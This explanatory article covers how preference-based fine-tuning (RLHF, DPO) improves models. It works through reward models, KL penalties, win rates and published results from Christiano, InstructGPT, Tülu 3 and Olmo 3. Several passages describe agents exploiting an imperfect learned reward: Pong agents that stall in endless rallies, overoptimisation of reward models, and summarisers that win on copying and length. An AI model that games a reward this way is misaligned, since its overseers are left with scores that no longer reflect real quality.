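# How fast models improve when trained on human preference comparisons, and why

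## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what does it mean for it to be fast?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains an AI model on human judgements of which of two outputs is better. A person reads two answers to the same question, or watches two short clips of a simulated robot, and picks one. Training then makes the model produce more of what people pick. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT.

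*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from preferences to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011, before it was used to train chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) then made it work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which have no obvious scoring formula, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. That hour doesn't include the robot's practice time.

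### From predicting text to answering people

Preference training comes after other stages of training. The first, and usually by far the largest, is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (2026), two models were given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

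Another example from Lambert's book is a prompt with no single right answer, in which someone writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A base model might add another paragraph of worry in the same voice, because posts like that often continue that way. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers written by people, so that it replies to the user instead of continuing their message.

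The SFT model might give two quite different replies to the same prompt. Answer A sympathises, suggests one quick practice run, and advises picking the one or two points that matter most. Answer B tells the person they'll be fine and should stop overthinking it. Both are competent. SFT can't directly express that A is better than B, because it only supplies text to copy. In a comparison, a labeller picks A, and that choice is recorded as one preference label, "A over B".

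Later work modified the recipe from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked model outputs for another 33,000 prompts. The team used those rankings to train a reward model, a network that scores each answer, and then used reinforcement learning to push the SFT model towards high-scoring answers. They named the result InstructGPT.

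Training recipes have since changed. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used roughly a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, and Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many training rounds. Most recipes still teach format first and preferences after.

### How a pick becomes a score

Turning picks into scores takes a model of how people choose. The usual one, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that the odds of a pick depend on the gap between two scores:

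P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the warm answer scores 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller picks the warm one. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and a gap of 0 would give 50%. Adding ten to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only relative to the other answer's score.

The reward model is usually the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its loss on each comparison is −log P(the answer the labeller picked). With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all comparisons, which widens the score gap between two answers when people consistently prefer one to the other.

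People are not very consistent when they compare outputs. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted labellers' choices with 72% accuracy for those whose comparisons were used in training and 70% for those held out. Christiano and colleagues accounted for some of this inconsistency in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

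Kaufmann and colleagues point to a practical benefit of training a separate reward model to score outputs, rather than training directly on the picks. Once the reward model has learned from the labelled outputs, the main model can train on outputs that no human ever sees. Christiano and colleagues' agents got human feedback on less than 1% of what they did.

### Chasing the score on a leash

With a reward model in hand, the last stage trains the policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs. The standard objective is to maximise

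expected reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, which is normally the SFT model. To compute it, we take the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, then average over the policy's own outputs. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

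In a toy case, the model can only give answer A or answer B, and it starts by giving each half the time. With the scores above, its average reward is 1.0. If training makes it give A 90% of the time, the average reward rises to 1.4, at a distance of 0.37 nats from the starting model. With a β of 0.5, the penalty is 0.18, so the net gain is about 0.22. If training continues until the model always gives A, the reward reaches 1.5, but the distance grows to 0.69 nats and the net gain falls to 0.15. The objective is therefore higher if training stops at 90%. The penalty can be much weaker in practice. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02.

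The penalty for drifting from the SFT model is there because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. The reward model was trained on outputs like those of the SFT model, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from them. The penalty also keeps some variety in the answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removes the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution that ties every reward function to one best policy, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy's own probabilities. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, so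 the extra term cancels, leaving the reward model's loss with scores computed from the policy's probabilities. If training has doubled the probability of the warm answer and halved that of the blunt one, and β is 0.1, the implied gap between their scores is 0.14. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a larger weight when the model ranks them in the wrong order. Without that weighting, the team found that the model could degenerate. DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning because it needs no sampling during training, and it did at least as well in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

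Training on verifiable rewards differs from both methods because the reward comes from an automatic check rather than a comparison, such as whether the answer to a sum matches the known answer or a program passes its tests. No such check exists in the case of the panicking presenter. The distinction matters for dating and attributing gains because modern recipes often use both kinds of training. Tülu 3 followed its preference stage with a small run on about 10,000 checkable prompts, and Lambert places the main innovation in post-training (everything after pretraining) now in training on verifiable rewards. An improvement in a 2026 model's mathematics is therefore poor evidence about the effect of comparisons unless someone has measured the stages separately.

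### What counts as improvement

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed opponent's. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the team gave GPT-3 a well-chosen prompt with a few examples, the figure fell to 71%, even though InstructGPT had not changed. A win rate is therefore very hard to interpret without knowing the opponent.

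Elo ratings, which come from chess, put many opponents on one scale. A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, so a reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. The 85% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 300 points, and the 71% rate to about 155.

In experiments, the gold reward is the score from a judge that stands in for humans. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed reward model as the judge because asking people at every step of training would cost too much. A second reward model was trained on the fixed model's labels, and the gold score then showed whether training a language model against the second reward model also improved its score from the first. DPO has no separate reward model to check, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*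 (2024) used GPT-4's win rates as the gold score instead. "Gold" describes the judge's role in the experiment and doesn't guarantee that its judgments are good.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right.

Different measures of improvement can move in opposite directions, as they did in the InstructGPT work. Labellers preferred the plain reinforcement-learning version to GPT-3, but it did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and translation from French. Mixing some pretraining text back into the updates recovered much of the lost performance but barely changed the labellers' preferences, so the win rate reflected neither the decline nor the recovery. Similarly, in the SFT stage, the model got worse at predicting unseen example answers after a single pass through the data, yet further passes kept raising both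 its reward-model score and its human ratings.

A model's score on each measure depends on what the judge can see and has been told to value. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also asked labellers to reward humility about what one can know. They suspect this is partly why InstructGPT, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, replied that nobody could accurately predict it, although the pumpkin would most likely explode. Lambert notes that SFT on a few thousand examples can raise scores on chat evaluations such as AlpacaEval but does not always improve harder skills.

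### Fast per what?

Even with a fixed measure of improvement, speed has to be measured relative to some other quantity. Researchers use at least five: comparisons, sampled outputs, KL divergence, compute and calendar time. Here is how two of the runs above compare on three of these.

| Axis | Atari agents (Christiano and colleagues) | InstructGPT 175B (Ouyang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,500 | rankings for 33,000 prompts |
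| Sampled outputs | 50 million timesteps of play | 256,000 answers |
| Compute | about a day on one graphics processor | 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 to pretrain GPT-3 |

An Atari agent can learn a video game from a few thousand human comparisons, which take a person about five hours to make. Its learning looks fast when its score is plotted against comparisons but slow when plotted against timesteps, because it needs some 9,000 steps of play for every comparison. Switching axes changes the shape of the curve as well as its scale, because Christiano and colleagues asked for labels quickly at the start and more slowly later on.

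InstructGPT looks quick when measured by compute, since its reinforcement-learning run used under 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining had taken. That share has been growing: DeepSeek R1, a later model trained largely on verifiable rewards, used about 5% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. How quick InstructGPT looks when measured by comparisons depends on how they are counted. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of four contains 6 pairs while a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts yield at least several hundred thousand comparisons. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so that total overstates the information in them. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

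KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, whereas the other axes measure things a team pays for. The 2022 overoptimisation study found that reinforcement learning was slower on this axis than best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-N needs no further training of the policy, but it needs N samples for every answer each time anyone uses it, so the sampling soon adds up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the earlier result as gold reward rising like the square root of the KL divergence before declining from overoptimisation. During the rise, doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence, so progress seems fast and then slow when plotted against KL, but steady when plotted against its square root. The 2026 paper also treats the distance a policy may move and the amount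 of preference data as separate budgets, which seems right, since a team can train for longer on the same labels.

Calendar time is the measure of speed that users notice, and the hardest to interpret. Lambert's example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute. Its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between a first version in autumn 2024 and a second in 2025, with most of the pretraining unchanged. But the update covered post-training as a whole, so the 13-point gain can't be attributed to preference data alone.

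### Four explanations

Researchers have four main explanations for large gains from few comparisons, and more than one can apply to the same run. The first is elicitation, in which the base model could already write the warm answer to the panicking presenter, and training makes it do so reliably. The second is learning in the ordinary sense, in which the comparisons teach the model something it could not do before. The third is narrowing, in which the model's output loses variety as it concentrates on the better answers it used to give some of the time. The fourth is that part of the gain comes from measurement, because judges and benchmarks overstate how much the answers improved.

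## How large and how fast have the measured gains been?

The record begins with Christiano and colleagues, who started every run from a randomly initialised network with no pretraining. Elicitation of existing abilities therefore can't explain anything their agents learned.

### Agents that started from nothing

Most of their experiments used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, all of which already had a scoring formula. The team hid the score from the agent, even blacking out the part of the Atari screen that displays it, and let the agent learn only from people's choices between clips of one or two seconds. They then used the hidden score to measure the agent's performance. This score didn't depend on the taste of the people giving feedback, so it was a better measure than work on language models has usually had.

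Each robotics agent was trained on 700 human comparisons. Contractors typically took three to five seconds on each, so the whole set took less than an hour of human time. The agents performed close to the level that ordinary reinforcement learning reaches with the true reward at every step. To measure the effect of human error, the team also used a synthetic labeller that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons were generally 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones, depending on the task. On the Ant robot, however, they were better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, and standing up was a useful step towards walking. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The team guessed that this was because a learned reward function also assigns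 reward to behaviour that usually comes just before success.

Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks. The overall finding of a near match is therefore safer to rely on than any difference between tasks.

Results on Atari, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were mixed. Agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic labels improved a lot but never caught up. Human labels mostly did as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be hard to follow, but human feedback beat the standard algorithm in the driving game Enduro. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, and labellers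 rewarded any progress towards doing so.

The backflip, which took 900 comparisons, came from a separate set of experiments on behaviours that had no scoring formula. The team also taught a simulated robot to run on one leg (800 comparisons) and an Enduro car to stay level with the traffic (about 1,300). In these experiments, the researchers did the labelling themselves and judged success by watching the agent, so these are the least well measured results in the paper.

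In an ablation (a test that removes part of the method) that matters for later work, the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it. They used synthetic labels, and the agents performed poorly. Early clips show only incompetent play, so a reward model fitted to them captures only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximises that part can behave bizarrely. In Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

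The team estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labelling, assuming five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would save little, since computing already cost about as much as labelling. But labelling cost so little only because the agents got so much inexpensive practice between comparisons.

### The first language models

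Language-model results from before 2025 come from models that are long obsolete, but the early experiments are still worth knowing because they were simple enough to isolate what the comparisons did.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, to continue passages from books. Hired labellers picked the best of four continuations, looking for happy text in one experiment and vivid description in another. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. InstructGPT was later preferred to GPT-3 by about the same margin.

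Quadrupling the data to 20,000 choices made almost no difference. Judges preferred the model with more data 52% of the time in one experiment and 53% in the other. It also didn't matter whether labellers judged fresh outputs during training or only the original model's outputs. The team connected this to earlier evidence that pretrained language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples. If a model can already tell happy prose from gloomy, it only has to learn which people prefer.

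A simulation with a smaller model suggests that the win rate may also have been too coarse to show further progress. When an automatic sentiment classifier provided the labels, it took 20,000 to 60,000 queries to do nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's score.

After reinforcement learning with 60,000 human labels, labellers preferred a summarisation model to its untuned version for 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles. They also preferred its summaries to those written by people, 96% and 84% of the time. But the model was mostly copying. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, though it was good at skipping irrelevant openings. Labellers slightly preferred the output of a simple rule that takes the first three sentences of the text, which beat the model in 55% of the Reddit comparisons and 60% of the news ones.

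Copying made the summaries more truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, and 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones made only claims that the source supported. For the untuned model, the count was 6 out of 30 on each dataset. But the researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and not copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. Labellers and researchers chose the same Reddit summary out of four only 46% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

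Collecting labels during training seemed to help with summaries, but not with style. Labellers preferred the Reddit model trained this way to one trained on the same number of labels collected beforehand, 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction but 64% according to its results table. The team warn that training runs vary considerably. For example, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit.

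A year later, several of the same people published *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches and supervised their labellers closely. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, though on an easier choice between two summaries. They started from models that already had supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, so the gain measures what comparisons add beyond imitating those summaries.

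People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time, versus 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. That is a gap of about 125 Elo points. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, the figure was about 70%, or about 65% after controlling for length. Differences in length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. Without news-specific training, it also summarized news articles almost as well as a model trained on news.

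This gain took much more computing and human time than teaching the backflip. Reinforcement learning on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and the labelling took thousands of hours. Comparisons were slow because labellers had to read a post and two summaries, and even a total of 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes each. It was also too expensive to run the most useful control, which would have been to put the same effort into collecting high-quality example summaries and train on those. The supervised models had instead imitated whatever Reddit users had written. Some of the lead may therefore come from careful data collection, and would have appeared with good examples too.

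| Experiment | Starting model | Comparisons | Judge | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robotics | untrained network | 700 | contractors, one researcher | hidden true reward | close to training on the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | untrained network | 5,500 | contractors | hidden game score | mixed, from failure on Qbert to a win on Enduro |
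| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | untrained network | 900 | the researchers | watching the agent | reliable backflips |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 5,000 choices among four | hired labellers | win rate against the starting model | 88% and 86% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 60,000 choices among four | hired labellers | win rate against human-written summaries | 96% |
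| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | SFT model, 1.3 billion parameters | 64,832 | hired labellers | win rate against human-written summaries | 61% |

The two bottom rows show how win rates can mislead when compared across studies. Both compare a model's summaries with ones written by Reddit users, and by the percentage alone, the 2019 copying model was far better than the larger, more carefully trained 2020 model. But the 2020 team had filtered the posts and had also taught its labellers to judge differently.

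### Feedback in rounds

Ziegler and colleagues found continuous feedback hard to manage. By the time they noticed a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. Gathering all the feedback beforehand risked the sort of failure seen in Pong. They recommended collecting feedback in batches, training on each one before collecting the next from the improved model.

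In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated both the reward model and the policy with fresh human feedback roughly once a week. They reported better performance on almost all the language benchmarks they ran, although the effects differed by model size. The training was also compatible with specialised training in skills such as Python programming. The plain reinforcement-learning version of InstructGPT had become worse on several benchmarks, but Bai and colleagues' results suggest that preference training doesn't have to cause such losses.

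Weekly updates improve the model but make it harder to tell what caused the improvement. Each new version draws on more comparisons, uses a newer reward model and has had more training than the last, so its gains can't all be attributed to the added comparisons.

Meta took the same approach with *Llama 2* (2023), a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters. The team first trained a chat model by supervised fine-tuning, then kept gathering preference data as the model improved. They considered this crucial to stop the reward model from becoming unreliable, the problem the Pong ablation exposed. *IterAlign* (2024), a later paper on alignment methods, puts the total at over a million human annotations, at least 200 times the number of human choices used to train GPT-2 to write cheerful text.

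The Llama 2 chat models generally beat existing open models on the helpfulness and safety benchmarks that Meta tested. That result reflects the whole pipeline, including pretraining, so it doesn't give a gain per comparison. A few thousand comparisons were enough for one narrow style, while Meta collected hundreds of times more for a general assistant.

### What the preference stage adds in open recipes

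To measure the preference stage separately, a team has to score the same model before and after that stage. The Allen Institute for AI has published such scores for two generations of models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to Meta's Llama 3.1. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the same order on the institute's own base model to train a version called Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers.

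The preference data in these recipes are largely synthetic, with language models doing work that earlier projects gave to paid labellers. Lambert and colleagues count 354,192 preference instances for Tülu 3, about a third of the rounded figure of one million given in Lambert's later textbook. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives about 200,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Olmo 3 Instruct, a sister model without the long reasoning, used about 260,000 pairs after some 2.2 million SFT examples.

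The next table shows the average benchmark score at each stage. Lambert and colleagues published their own averages, while the Olmo figures are simple averages of all 17 scores in Ettinger and colleagues' tables. The two sets of benchmarks differ, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Model | After SFT | After preference stage | After final RL | Preference stage's share of the gain since SFT |
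|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 91% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 100% |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 66% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 | 44% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 53% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 69.7 | 71.7 | 76.3 | 30% |

The preference stage adds between two and four points everywhere. Its share of the gain falls mainly because the final stage has grown. Olmo 3.1 Think is the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think with its last stage extended from 750 steps to 2,300, and that extension alone took the preference stage's share from 53% to 30%. (The final stage in Olmo 3 also trains on general chat, so not all of its gain comes from checkable answers.)

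The gains behind these averages are uneven across tests. In Tülu 3, much of the improvement comes from AlpacaEval 2, a length-corrected chat test in which a language model compares each answer with a fixed opponent's. The 8B model's win rate on it rose from 12.4% to 33.5% in the preference stage, which accounts for over 40% of the rise in that model's average. For the 405B model, the test accounts for about 90% of the rise. Without AlpacaEval 2, the 405B model's average rose by only about a quarter of a point from preference training, compared with a full point from verifiable rewards. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9 in the preference stage, then rose to 67.3 with verifiable rewards.

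The preference stage improved math as well as chat. It raised the 8B model's MATH score from 31.5 to 42.0, and training with verifiable rewards then added less than two points. The model's score on grade-school arithmetic problems rose from 76.2 to 84.3 in the preference stage, but safety scores dropped at all three model sizes.

Olmo 3 Think gained more broadly. At 32 billion parameters, the preference stage raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9. The gain was larger at 7 billion, and both gains were much larger than the run-to-run variation that Ettinger and colleagues measured. Scores on two tests of following precise instructions fell slightly at both sizes.

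The 32B model's AlpacaEval score rose from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6 in the preference stage, fell to 74.2 in the final stage, and returned to 69.1 after the extended run. The programming gain remained, with a final score of 83.3. Later training can evidently undo the effects of preference training that people would notice most while leaving others in place.

Subtracting one column from the next also misses part of the preference stage's contribution, because some of the gain in the final column depends on that stage having come first. Ettinger and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning produced larger improvements after DPO than directly after SFT.

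All these shares leave out the jump from the base model to the SFT model, which is much larger. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8 on MATH. After SFT, the Think model scored 95.6, and the two later stages together added half a point. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the score rose from 77.6 for the base model to 88.8 after SFT, 89.1 after the preference stage and 89.8 after the final stage. On both tests, SFT accounts for more than 90% of the total rise and the preference stage for less than 3%. The comparison favors SFT, because the Think models could write tens of thousands of words of reasoning before answering, and a MATH score above 95 left the later stages little room to improve.

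The preference stage looks much better when its gains are measured against compute. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 18 hours to try a range of learning rates for DPO on the 32B model, with 64 GPUs per job. A single run therefore used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours, roughly a thousandth of what the main pretraining run took, and raised the average by two points. The extended reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 ran for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, and raised the average by just under three points. It used about a hundred times the compute for about one and a half times the gain, though this comparison excludes the resources needed to produce the preference pairs.

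## How can so few comparisons change a model so much?

People judge only a small sample of the model's outputs, and a reward model scores the rest. Christiano and colleagues considered having people score everything, but reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch it all would cost too much. Kaufmann and colleagues describe using a reward model as a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one.

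### Many samples for each label

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in enough detail to count the answers it sampled. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on simulated feedback from a reward model, which they had built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. For each prompt, the Gemma model wrote sixteen answers, and the simulator chose between two of them. The researchers used that choice to update a second, smaller reward model, which then ranked all sixteen. They trained the Gemma model on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Then they sampled sixteen answers to another prompt and trained on the two highest- and two lowest-scoring, without a label. The Gemma model therefore wrote 32 answers for every label, or 640,000 in a run with 20,000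 labels.

The reward model also sets the strength of each update. Apart from a small constant that keeps training stable, the weight on an answer is its predicted chance of beating its partner, minus one half. If the warm reply to the panicking presenter has a 73% chance against the blunt one, training makes the warm reply more likely, with a weight of 0.23, and the blunt one less likely, with the same weight. The team also tried updating the policy directly from the picks, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than training on comparisons gathered beforehand, but far worse than the version with a reward model.

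It isn't obvious why the reward model helps, because it learns from the same comparisons that could train the policy directly. It can't add information about what people prefer, and neither can sampling more answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that under idealised conditions, training through a reward model leads to the same policy as training directly on the comparisons. The main condition is that the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions.

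Their experiments came out differently. Working with Pythia, a family of small open models, they used DPO to train a policy to summarise Reddit posts, and trained a reward model on the same comparisons. They sampled 25 summaries per post from this policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO again with the top-ranked summary as the winner and the bottom-ranked one as the loser. The new policy had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, without any new human labels.

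Swamy and colleagues think a few comparisons can change a model so much because judging is easier to learn than writing. A reward model only has to recognise a good summary, so it can learn from fewer comparisons than a policy that has to write one. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that a fairly simple judge rates highly. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Extra samples alone don't explain the change, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely raised the win rate further. They tested five other explanations and claim only that they found the least evidence against their own.

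Christiano and colleagues' robotics results fit the same explanation. The hidden rewards were simple formulas based on distances, positions and velocities, so 700 comparisons could plausibly be enough to estimate them fairly well. Learning to control the robot's joints took far more practice.

### From scores to probabilities

DPO relies on the exact solution to the standard objective, which takes only a few lines to derive. Write p₀(y) for the reference policy's probability of answer y to some prompt, p(y) for the trained policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is

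J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y))

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to one, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and the objective becomes

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*)

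Z doesn't depend on the trained policy, so training can only affect the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore p\* itself:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as a case of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, and the exponential of the reward acts as the evidence that updates it.

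For example, suppose the panicking presenter can get only three replies, and β is 1.

| Reply | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Decent | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Dividing the third column of numbers by its total, 2.38, gives the last column. The mean reward rises from 0.40 to 1.55, and the new policy is 0.68 nats from the old one. The objective, which is the mean reward minus the penalty, rises from 0.40 to 0.87. The model could already produce all three replies before training, but the excellent one now comes up more than two times in five instead of once in twenty. Someone who asks once and reads one reply could easily take this for a much more capable model.

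Because the reward is in an exponent, modest differences in score can produce large changes in behaviour. The likelihood of the excellent reply relative to the bland one rose by a factor of 20. With β at 0.5, the factor would be about 400, the excellent reply would come up 89% of the time, and the mean reward would reach 2.74, at 2.37 nats. With the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, a gap of a single point would give a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Real runs stop long before reaching that factor. When β is this low, the formula shows the direction of training, but the length of the run largely determines how far the policy moves.

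### Replies the model never gives

If a reply's old probability is zero, its new probability is also zero, because zero times any exponential is zero. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has nearly the same effect. Suppose the presenter could also get a brilliant reply with an old probability of one in a million. That reply would need a reward of nearly 15 to come up as often as the other three combined.

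Sampling makes this worse, because reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model produces. In sixteen samples, a reply with a probability of 5% has a 56% chance of appearing at least once, while a reply with a probability of 0.1% has a 1.6% chance. According to The RLHF Book, many teams training on verifiable rewards deal with this by keeping only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. If the model solves a problem in all of its attempts or in none, every attempt gets the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce.

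The old probabilities limit real training less strictly than they limit the formula, mainly because a network uses the same parameters to produce every reply. The formula instead lets the probability of each reply to each prompt change independently. An update to a network that makes one reply kinder can also make kind replies more likely on prompts that never came up in training, including replies that were previously too rare to sample. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's blog post, adds that in large models a small change to the parameters can change behaviour a lot.

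Repeated rounds also loosen the limit if the reference policy moves between them. Suppose a second round starts from the new probabilities in the table and keeps the same rewards. The probability of the excellent reply then rises to 89%, the same result as one round with half the β. Asghari and colleagues penalise distance from a running average of the policy's recent weights, so their reference moves throughout training. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses an online method that ties every update to the original reference policy. More rounds then improve the estimate of the reward without letting the policy drift further for the same reward.

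The objective is also an idealisation. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO, two widely used training algorithms, only approximate it. According to the RLHF Book, many teams training reasoning models on verifiable rewards have dropped the KL penalty because those rewards are harder to over-optimise than a reward model's scores.

### A few kilobytes of preferences

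A comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information. At most, then, 20,000 comparisons carry 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, which is about the size of 400 words of plain text. Asghari and colleagues' Gemma model has 450,000 parameters for each of those bits.

The amount of useful information is smaller because labellers are inconsistent. If every comparison had a right answer and labellers made independent mistakes, the 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers would mean each was right about 84% of the time. Each comparison would then carry about 0.36 bits, and all 20,000 together less than a kilobyte. This estimate is rough because some disagreement reflects different tastes.

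Reinforcement learning absorbs little information per sampled output, too. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why this is true of policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models. These methods sample an output, calculate which change to the weights would make it more likely, and multiply that change by a number that depends on how the reward compares with the average. Only that number contains information about what the trainers want. If the reward only marks outputs as right or wrong, the number provides roughly one bit per output, regardless of the output's length or the model's size. Supervised training gets a signal from every token (a word or piece of a word), and typical datasets contain about one bit per token.

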